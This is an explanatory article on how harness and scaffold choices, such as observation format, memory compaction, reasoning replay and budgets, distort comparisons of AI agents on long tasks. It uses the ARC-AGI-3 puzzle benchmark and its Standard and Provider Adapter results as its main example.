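# How harness and scaffold differences distort comparisons of long-horizon AI agents

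## What a harness is and what a comparison can ask

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps. It takes in information, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and returns text. A model alone cannot play a game or repair software. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model answers one prompt and stops, with no memory from one call to the next. The harness is the software that gives the model the state of the task, carries out the action it requests, keeps a record and calls it again.

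Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, usually give one score per model, but changing the harness can change that score a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games in one harness and 98.6% in another, at the same reasoning effort setting, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the games. The problem is worst on long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps, because an early mistake or a lost piece of information affects everything after it.

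Many writers call a harness a scaffold, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Hugging Face also records a narrower usage, in which the scaffold is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, the format of a reply) and the harness is the program that calls the model and runs its tools. People who train models sometimes need that distinction, but it doesn't matter for reading a score, since both parts lie outside the model and both affect the result. "Harness" can therefore refer to both. An evaluation harness is separate software that hands out the test tasks and grades the outcomes.

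### One step of the loop

FT09 is a game in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that ARC Prize released in 2026. The player sees a board of coloured tiles but is not told the rules or what the controls do. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) explains that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, and that clicking a tile changes it to its next colour. Later levels add controls that change several tiles together.

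A step begins when the game sends the harness a frame. In ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, a frame is a grid of at most 64 by 64 cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 15 that stands for a colour. The harness then builds the model's input, usually by combining an instruction, some record of earlier turns and the new frame. The instruction can be very short. The one in the benchmark's technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers only how to reply.

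Suppose the model then replies that the lower-left tile has the wrong colour and asks to click on it. The harness must find this request in the reply and turn it into a move before anything happens in the game. ARC Prize's testing software accepts either plain text containing the name of an available action or a structured record containing exactly one action. A click must also include whole-number coordinates between 0 and 63. Once the harness passes the click to the game, the tile changes colour and the game returns a new frame.

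Coding agents go through the same cycle with different tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model generates a command to list the files in a directory, and the harness runs it, appends the output to the earlier input and queries the model again.

After each action, the harness stores the result and checks whether to continue. The sample program in ARC Prize's *Create Your Own Agent* does this with two short functions. One ends the run when the game is won. The other picks the next action, which is a restart if the game was lost. Codex's loop instead ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

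Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use notation that specifies exactly what the harness and the model each do in the loop. The state sₜ is everything the agent holds at step t, including any stored memory. The harness applies a function c, which selects and formats some of it. The model, whose trained weights are θ, then draws an action aₜ from the probability distribution π_θ(· | c(sₜ)). The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the harness computes sₜ₊₁ from sₜ, aₜ and oₜ. The model's choice therefore depends on sₜ only through c(sₜ). An agent that discovers on the first level of FT09 that clicks cycle the colours can use this on the sixth level only if the harness includes the discovery in the model's input, or includes enough old frames for the model to work it out again.

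### The parts that vary

ARC-AGI-3 leaves most of these choices to whoever builds the harness. The first is the observation format. Lehmann and Vahdati list raw images, grids of symbols, summaries of the objects on the board, and records of what changed since the last move, alone or in combination. For FT09, the agent could receive 4,096 numbers, or one line of text for a particular tile's change from blue to red. With the single line, whoever wrote the code that produces it has already done some of the perceptual work for the agent.

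Tools extend what the agent can do between moves. With a code interpreter, an agent could write a program to search for a colouring of the FT09 board that satisfies every patterned tile. ARC Prize observed Astra writing similar programs in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols. ARC Prize advises reading such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

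A harness needs a memory policy because a long run will overfill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one time. The harness can drop the oldest turns (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). It can also send the model's earlier private reasoning back at later steps (reasoning replay, which OpenAI calls retained reasoning) or discard that reasoning after every move. Bolin writes that Codex compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length. ARC Prize's Standard harness relies on visible notes that the model chooses to carry forward.

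The budget is the limit on actions, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). What counts toward the limit matters as much as its size. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves made in the game, not reasoning or tool calls, so an agent with a code interpreter can try ten plans in its own simulation and have only the moves it then plays counted. For each completed level, the benchmark's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the agent's number and squares the result. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit for that level. In official runs, the harness also stops the agent at five times the human median number of actions.

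Harnesses also differ in how they handle retries and when they stop a run. If a reply contains no valid action, or the connection to the model fails, the harness can ask again, skip the turn or record a failure. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, tested the same open models through different hosting companies. It retried failed requests up to three times and then marked the question wrong. Refused requests substantially lowered some hosts' scores. A harness may stop the run when the model wins, when the budget runs out, or when the model announces that it has finished. Under the last rule, a model that declares success too early can't complete the rest of the task, whereas another harness might have made it check its work.

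Every score on a long task depends on some harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* report said that the official leaderboard would use no harness, meaning no help specific to the games. But the runs still had an instruction, a required reply format, a rule for carrying replies forward and a limit on actions. Together these make up a thin harness, and ARC Prize now calls its minimal setup the Standard harness.

### The same loop in reinforcement learning

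The word "agent" and the loop itself come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program receives an observation from an environment and returns an action; the environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the program's policy, the probability it gives to each action in each situation, so that it collects more reward. For much of the 2010s, researchers compared such programs on Atari 2600 games, chiefly through the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that put dozens of games behind a single interface. The agent saw the screen, chose joystick moves and received the game's points as reward. Researchers typically trained one method on each game separately and then averaged the results, often after scaling them against a human player's score. These tests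 also had code between the game and the learner, which determined details such as how many frames each move lasted and whether a lost life ended the attempt. Atari programs learned by changing their own weights over millions of frames of play, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so whatever it learns about FT09 has to be stored in the text that the harness keeps.

### When the harness is a confound

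A confound is a factor that differs between the things being compared and also affects the outcome, so its effect can't be separated from theirs. Suppose one laboratory runs its model on FT09 with object summaries and a code interpreter, another runs its own model on bare grids of numbers, and the first model finishes more levels. Crediting the gap to the models would be a guess, because the summaries or the interpreter could have produced it.

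The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes an extreme case, an open-source "harness" built by ARC Prize that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. The score therefore provides no information about any model. Ordinary harnesses have smaller effects, but they are still large compared with the score differences people argue over. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software projects, Epoch AI reported that changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

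Using the same harness for every model removes this confound, but the choice of harness can still change the ranking. Imagine that model A scores 50 in a plain harness and 60 in a richer one, while model B scores 55 in both. A loses the first comparison and wins the second, although both models used the same harness each time. The richer harness helps A more than B, which statisticians call an interaction. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues, who split the variance in scores among model, harness and interaction, want the harness disclosed with every ranking.

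Whether the harness is a confound depends on the claim a reader draws from the score. Nobody deploys a model without a harness, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so separating the two may look artificial. A company choosing between Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gets a model and a harness together, and if one product wins because its harness handles errors better, that is a good reason to buy it. In that comparison, the harness is part of what is being measured. Anthropic likewise defines evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together". The harness becomes a confound when someone reads the products' scores as a ranking of models, even if the software is identical.

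### Three questions

To compare models under the same conditions, an evaluator needs a common harness, applied unchanged to every model, and the result holds for that harness. ARC Prize says its Standard harness, a minimal interface designed to favour no provider, is meant for this kind of comparison.

A comparison can also measure how well each model can do at its best. Identical conditions may get in the way of this, because a setup that suits one model can hold another back. The evaluator has to work to bring out each model's best performance, which is called elicitation. One way is to use a provider harness, which relies on the context and tool features a developer built for its own model. ARC Prize runs such a condition under the name Provider Adapter. Any score obtained this way is a lower bound, because a better harness may raise it. This approach also introduces a new confound. If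 engineers spent a year on one model's setup and a week on another's, part of the gap between the scores comes from the difference in engineering.

The remaining question is how well the systems people use perform. To answer it, the evaluator tests the product as shipped, with its default settings, and reports the version and date with the score. Epoch AI nearly merges this question with that of best performance, because it recommends a standard harness for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the frontier of capability. The advice is practical, since developers of good products have done a lot of work to elicit the model's capabilities. But a product also has to be affordable, fast and suited to many kinds of task, so its score may not be close to the best its model could reach.

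One model's scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games vary widely with the harness and its settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness of the time and 38.3% once OpenAI had turned on reasoning replay and compaction. According to Lehmann and Vahdati, the same model reached 100% in harnesses that people had steered towards these games. The 13.3% score is the one to compare with other models' results from the official harness. The 38.3% score better reflects the model customers use, because it comes from settings OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex, but it doesn't test either product. The 100% score shows that the model can solve the games with enough help, but an unknown share of the credit belongs to the engineers, who could study the public games beforehand. These scores answer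 different questions, so none is an error, and averaging them would not answer any of the questions better. ARC Prize now publishes Standard and Provider Adapter results on the same leaderboard under separate labels.

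## The case for one common harness

A common harness makes the comparison between models a controlled experiment. If two models play the same games through the same software, with the same instruction, tools and limits, only the model differs, so any repeatable gap between the scores must come from the model. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the function c that builds the model's input stays fixed and only the weights θ change.

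Results from ARC-AGI-3 show how misleading a comparison can be when models run in different harnesses. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes its theory of a game as a program. The harness checks the program against every move so far and uses it to search for a plan. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code and 99.2% in Schema, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% and 86.1%. Fable 5 leads by about 13 points in both harnesses. But if one team had tested Opus 4.8 in Schema and another had tested Fable 5 in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 would have appeared to lead by about 27 points.

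Mismatched comparisons do reach the public. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which was still far ahead of Sol, but by 55 points instead of 92.

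A common harness also removes an advantage that has little to do with the models. Schema raised each model's score by 34 to 41 points compared with its usual coding harness. If laboratories could bring their own harnesses to an official test, a laboratory that could afford a specialised team might gain that many points, while a small developer with an equally good model could not.

### The games and the hidden sets

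ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In each of its 135 games, the player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click, and must work out the rules and the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the game g50t, in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan runs in which ghosts hold switches open.

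*ARC-AGI-3* describes games designed without words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on basic ideas that people bring to any new situation, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and later ones combine rules the player has already met. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

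The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 in a semi-private set, which it uses to test commercial models over the internet, and another 55 in a fully private set for its prize competition. The hidden games matter because a fixed harness doesn't stop a developer from studying the test.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the public set as materially easier than the private one, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Until this discrepancy is resolved, a gap between a system's public and hidden scores is weak evidence of overfitting, because a difference in difficulty could also produce it.

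### From moves to a score

To the squared ratio of human moves to agent moves, the full RHAE formula adds a limit on each level's score and a weight for each level. Let hₗ be the human baseline for level l and aₗ the number of moves the agent took to complete it. The level score is

Sₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²)

and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the game score is

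E = min((1 + 2 + … + k) / W, (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / W), where W = 1 + 2 + … + n.

Each level's weight is therefore its number, so late levels count most. The benchmark score is the average of E over all the games. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. The text beside it gives 115% as the maximum, and Fox and colleagues, who scored their runs with the official software, also apply the limit after squaring.)

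ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level by ranking the first-time players who completed it by their number of moves and taking the upper median, which is third place among four or five players. Before April 14, 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline was the second-best player and level scores were capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the rules changed because an unlucky early choice could put the best route out of reach on at least one level, and because a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still could not score 100% for the game. The change raised scores by about half a point.

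Consider an imaginary game with three levels.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56, reduced to 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The last column adds up to 4.65, and dividing by W = 6 gives a game score of 77.5%. If the agent had never finished level 3, it would have scored 1.65 / 6, or 27.5%. The first term in the formula for E caps the game score at 100% for an agent that finishes every level, and lower for one that doesn't. An agent that cleared only the first two levels, both at the maximum score, would score 3.45 / 6, or 57.5%, without the cap, but the cap for two levels out of three is 3 / 6, so it would get 50%.

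Squaring makes RHAE sensitive to the harness. Suppose the harness drops an early discovery from the model's input, and the agent spends 15 extra moves on level 3 finding it again. The level score falls from 1.00 to 0.44, and the game score falls from 77.5% to just under 50%. A measure that counted only completed levels would not change.

### The March 2026 policy

ARC Prize's no-harness policy of March 2026 gave every model the same short instruction and no tools, because ARC Prize wanted to discount two kinds of overfitting.

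Task-specific overfitting happens when the builder of a system knows which games it will be tested on. The builder might train a model on those games or write a harness after playing them. One line of code that marks the patterned tiles in FT09 as constraints would be enough to overfit a harness to that game. ARC Prize responded by keeping public-set scores off the official leaderboard.

Keeping the test games hidden does not prevent domain-specific overfitting, in which a builder who has never seen those games uses knowledge of what ARC-AGI-3 games are like. The builder could train a model on thousands of artificial lookalikes or fill the harness with advice for this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize counts even a hand-picked set of tools as this kind of help. It did not want the score to reflect "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a special-purpose system. It wanted a comparison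 with a person who walks into the testing centre with no briefing.

The policy removes the benefit of extra engineering only within the harness, which the evaluator controls. Developers can still train on tasks that resemble the benchmark, and ARC Prize believes that something similar happened, whether on purpose or not, with its earlier benchmarks. While solving one of those older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number, although its instructions did not give the code. The foundation also could not see what happened on a provider's servers, where *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that a model might be using tools. The current testing policy leaves such tools, including code execution, off by default, but a laboratory can still gain from engineering that it builds into the model or the service around it.

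ARC Prize accepts part of this deliberately. It expects the best general ideas to move from outside harnesses into the models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers first added this from outside the model, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Under a fixed thin harness, an idea starts to raise official scores once a provider builds it into the model it offers to everyone.

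### What the Duke harness showed

ARC Prize also had test results to support the policy. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves and boards. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a specially engineered harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

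This example supports the conclusion less well than it seems to. TR87 wasn't among the three games the researchers worked with, so the jump to 97.1% also shows a harness succeeding on an unseen game. Together, the two results show that the benefit can be extremely uneven. BP35 is also harder for people to finish. ARC Prize recorded 2 full solutions in 14 attempts, compared with 6 in 12 for TR87. But the ten best human runs on BP35 all cleared at least six of its nine levels, so difficulty for humans does not explain a score of zero.

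Later work by the Duke team weakens the conclusion further. With PRO-LONG, which keeps a complete log of the game and lets the model search it with code, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% across all 25 public games, with at most 500 moves in each. The games were already public by then, so some tuning to them is possible. But Fox and colleagues also tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, a long dungeon game with very different rules. GPT-5.6's best progress over five attempts averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the same coding agent without the log. Overfitting to ARC-AGI-3 can't easily explain that gain. A searchable record seems to be useful on long tasks in general, so a policy that excludes it leaves out some help that isn't specific to the benchmark.

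The common harness made conditions equal, but it also left scores so close to zero that the gaps between models were a poor basis for ranking them. At release, Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%.

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a confident but wrong theory of the game, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea and then failed to act on it. The official scores came from the common harness, but part of this comparison of behaviour did not. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning by default, so ARC Prize had to rerun it in a mode that drew out fuller explanations.

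### Tuning to the test

Epoch AI has a similar preference, based on coding benchmarks. It argues that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation", which means making successive small changes and keeping whatever raises the score. This can mislead even when nobody cheats, because an engineer who tries many versions of a prompt against the same tasks will keep some that suit those particular tasks and some that were just lucky.

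Trying many versions of a harness and keeping the best score can inflate a model's result through luck alone. Suppose an engineer tries 20 equally good versions, and chance moves each measured score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 3.7 points above the true level on average. A rival model that gets only one attempt would start about that far behind on average.

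Epoch AI gives mini-SWE-agent as an example of a standard harness for comparing models. It has around 200 lines of code and a single tool, which runs shell commands. A comparison that uses a shared harness can still be unfair, because the harness's developers may have spent months adjusting it to one model's behaviour. Fox and colleagues observe that specialised ARC-AGI-3 harnesses are usually tuned in this way. A small harness like mini-SWE-agent, with one tool and a short prompt, leaves fewer places for such adjustments, and outsiders can read all of it.

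### Is a minimal harness neutral?

The main objection is that even a minimal harness involves choices that can favour some models over others. One such choice is how to handle a malformed reply. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the software requests another reply when a structured one is invalid. These retries don't count as moves, so frequent formatting errors don't lower a model's RHAE, whereas under a stricter rule they would use up turns.

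The format of the board probably matters much more. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of LS20. When the board was given as a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves without reaching the goal. When it was given as a picture, the model reached the goal in 12 to 24 moves, close to the human baseline of about 10. This was a single trial on one level, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference is very large and both forms contained the same information. In ARC Prize's tests, people saw a coloured board, while the official runs described it to the models in text. ARC Prize argues that both received identical information and that neither had an advantage. But a model trained on many text grids would have an advantage unrelated to learning new games.

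ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any skill a person can, should manage under those conditions. This is somewhat persuasive, because people often cope with unfamiliar controls and clumsy displays, and an agent that fails whenever the format changes lacks an ability that matters in practice. Later results also show that the interface is sufficient. No model reached 1% at the launch in March 2026, but Astra had reached 62.7% in the Standard harness by September, so the earlier models' low scores were not due to the interface making the games impossible.

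But the reply applies to general agents, and most comparisons are between models that are not general in this sense. If model A reads grids of text well and model B reads pictures well, the evaluator's choice of format decides which one wins, even though both formats contain the whole board and an AGI would handle either. The principle that a general agent should cope with any sufficient interface gives no reason to pick one format over the other. A low score in the Standard harness is good evidence that a model isn't yet a general agent, but weaker evidence that it is worse than a rival at exploring and planning, which is how leaderboard readers are likely to interpret it.

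The reply also leaves open what an agent should be allowed to remember between moves. The people who set the human baseline could remember their own thoughts. OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every move, and ARC Prize has since added the Provider Adapter condition, which preserves it. Astra's results in the Standard harness suggest that this matters. Astra scored 35.2% with private reasoning switched off, about twice its 17.5% at the low reasoning setting. One plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the Standard harness can carry forward, whereas a model that reasons privately loses most of that work. In the Provider Adapter condition, low reasoning no longer scored below no reasoning, with 98.0% for low and 96.7% for none.

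## The case for testing each model in its provider's setup

OpenAI's objection to the official harness is based on how it trains its models. In training, a model writes private reasoning before each reply or tool call, and that reasoning stays in the conversation for later steps, with compaction when the conversation grows too long. OpenAI runs its models the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes the reasoning after every move therefore tests the model under conditions that match neither its training nor those products. OpenAI's argument implies that the resulting score reflects a handicap created by the evaluator.

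The handicap could be severe in a game like FT09. Suppose the model works out in its hidden reasoning that a patterned tile forces two of its neighbours to be red, plans five clicks, and then replies with the first click and a short comment. If the harness keeps only the reply, the next input shows that click but not the deduction or the four remaining planned clicks. The model has to solve the puzzle again from the board before every move. A model that usually writes its plans in its visible replies would lose much less.

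If OpenAI is right, people drew the wrong conclusion from the low scores. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% "scandalous" and attributed it to the model. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* had earlier used ARC Prize's study of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to explain why both models scored under 1%. For that study, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. This method can find the step where a model went wrong, but it can't easily show whether the model reasoned badly or had lost earlier reasoning it needed.

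Some customers' agents probably do lose their reasoning between steps. OpenAI advises developers to move from its older Chat Completions API (the channel through which a customer's software calls the model) to its newer Responses API, to retain reasoning, and to turn on compaction. It would have little reason to give this advice if every developer already followed it. The case for testing OpenAI's models in OpenAI's setup is strongest for people who use the company's own products.

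### OpenAI's re-run

OpenAI published its experiment on July 29, 2026. Its staff had read some of Sol's attempts in the official harness and noticed that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the reasoning that led to them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

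OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API and changed two settings. It turned on reasoning replay, which only required sending the previous response's identifier with each new request, and it replaced truncation with compaction. The model still received each frame as text and still received no information about how its play would be scored. OpenAI also made a smaller change by setting the context limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters. It considers the two limits nearly equal here because most of the text was grids in which each character is one token.

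On the 25 public games, Sol's score at maximum reasoning effort rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so the two settings raised Sol's score from just over a quarter of the human average to about four-fifths.

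The official 7.8% does not belong in this comparison, because it came from the semi-private games. Zeng and colleagues list Sol's scores in the official harness as 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private set. The improvement on the public set was just under threefold, but it looks almost fivefold when measured from the semi-private score.

The comparison with Anthropic had a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that had given Claude Opus 5 the record five days earlier. But Opus 5's score was official, so it came from the semi-private games and the official harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that a short testing window allowed only a run at high effort, while Sol ran at maximum. Because the games, harness and effort setting all differed, the 8-point gap is almost no evidence of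 which model is better.

OpenAI was also testing its own model. It chose what to change after studying how that model failed on these games, and it would have had little reason to publish if the changes had made no difference. But OpenAI already used both settings in its products before the experiment, which left less room for tuning than a newly written harness would have. The direction of the result is credible, but an outside test on hidden games would be better evidence of its size.

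### Chollet's distinction

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded ARC Prize, replied in a statement quoted by The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted settings in a provider's API if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. Reasoning replay and compaction meet both conditions. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but accepted it as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

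The Decoder reads this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet did not withdraw the 7.8%, but he said ARC Prize and OpenAI had gone back and forth over how best to test OpenAI's models, especially over compaction. ARC Prize defended its standardised approach as the way to keep comparisons fair. According to the technology site Noqta, ARC Prize wanted the main leaderboard rows to show a model and its reasoning setting, without a full harness such as Codex or Claude Code.

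According to one complaint, the official software called the models through an older style of interface that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, Sol and the Claude models were running under different conditions even before OpenAI changed anything, which would weaken that defence.

Chollet's condition about reporting doesn't remove the parity problem. If one model ran with compaction and another without it, readers can see from a label that the settings differed, but they can't work out how many points the difference was worth without a run of each model under the other setting.

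### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which adds reasoning replay and compaction. It tested each setup at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize, and the gaps are calculated from them by subtraction.

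| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
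| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

This is much better evidence for OpenAI's argument than OpenAI's own experiment, because ARC Prize ran the test and the games were hidden. The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

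The harness also changes how much reasoning effort seems to matter. The six scores span 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Someone choosing an effort setting for a product with persistent reasoning would overestimate how much effort matters if they relied on the Standard scores.

Despite the higher scores, the Provider Adapter run was cheaper at every effort level, and its cost fell steadily as effort rose. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Limiting the comparison to games solved in both matters because a stuck agent can keep using tokens until it reaches a limit. ARC Prize also recorded the Provider Adapter runs as about 3.66 times faster overall.

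The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* states that each score comes from a single run. It also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, which all twelve Astra runs exceeded, so ARC Prize must have made an exception. A 36-point gap is far too large to come from one lucky run, but the 1.5-point gap between high and extra high effort in the Provider Adapter could easily be luck.

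### When every score is close to 100%

The Provider Adapter results address OpenAI's complaint, but they leave very little room to rank strong models. The semi-private set has 55 games, so each is worth about 1.8 points. Astra's best and worst Provider Adapter scores are 3.2 points apart, less than the value of two games. If two rival models scored 98% and 99%, one bad game could account for the whole difference.

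RHAE also obscures differences at the top of the scale. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. A model that matched the baseline on every level would score 100%, slightly more than Astra, despite needing about twice as many moves. Raw move counts would show this difference.

### Publishing both results

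ARC Prize kept both harnesses because it considers them suited to separate questions. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two labels beside the scores, and its public testing software now includes both harnesses.

By December 2026, ARC Prize had scored other models in both setups. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the Provider Adapter, the first perfect score on the benchmark. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead shrinks from 20.5 points in the Standard harness to 2.5 in the Provider Adapter.

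Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Standard results at 81.2%, about 11 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra already has the highest possible score with the Provider Adapter, so Fable 5.2 could at best tie with it there. If Fable 5.2 scored any lower, the two models' ranking would depend on which setup was used.

The common harness barely separated the models in March, but by December the Standard harness spread three leading models over more than 30 points, while the two Provider Adapter scores were almost the same. This gives evaluators a practical reason to keep the Standard harness for ranking models. It doesn't refute OpenAI's argument, because the gaps could reflect something customers never notice, such as how well the models write notes to themselves.

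### Unequal engineering

Companies have put different amounts of work into their context features. If one provider's summaries reliably include the rules of a game and another's sometimes omit them, the first provider's model will score higher even when the two models reason equally well.

OpenAI's advice doesn't address this problem. It recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use its Responses API with retained reasoning and compaction. That is sensible for an OpenAI model, but an evaluator testing a Google or Anthropic model has to decide what counts as equivalent. One provider might offer better summaries, and another a context window long enough that its model seldom needs them. The argument from training and deployment supports testing each model in its own setup, but it gives no reason to think that the resulting scores rank the models independently of their setups.

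The size of each model's gain doesn't show whose engineering is better either. Gemini 4 Argon gained 47.7 points from the Provider Adapter and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 29.7, but GPT-6.2 Astra had no room to gain more. Gemini's larger gain may mean that Google's context features are very good, that the Standard harness suits Gemini badly, or only that Gemini started lower.

Some models may have no suitable provider setup. When the developer of an open model doesn't offer it through an API, ARC Prize uses another company's hosting service, which may lack context features designed for that model. The model would then have only a Standard score while its rivals had near-perfect ones, and many readers would compare the scores despite the different setups, as they did with Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%.

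An evaluator could reduce the inequality by replaying every model's reasoning and using the same summarising method for all of them. But this would require access to the reasoning, which some providers hide.

### Hidden reasoning

ARC Prize acknowledges that it can't see the reasoning state the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra. Agentpedia, a guide to AI agents, notes that OpenAI's compacted state is also opaque. Outsiders can therefore tell that information passed from one move to the next, but not what the information was.

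The Standard harness leaves a much better record. Astra's notes in one game included the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", part of a shorthand it had made up for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms. A reader who watches the replay can check whether the plan was right and whether Astra followed it. When the reasoning is hidden, the reader sees only the moves. If the agent suddenly repeats an old mistake, the reader can't tell whether the summary lost a rule or the model ignored one that was still there.

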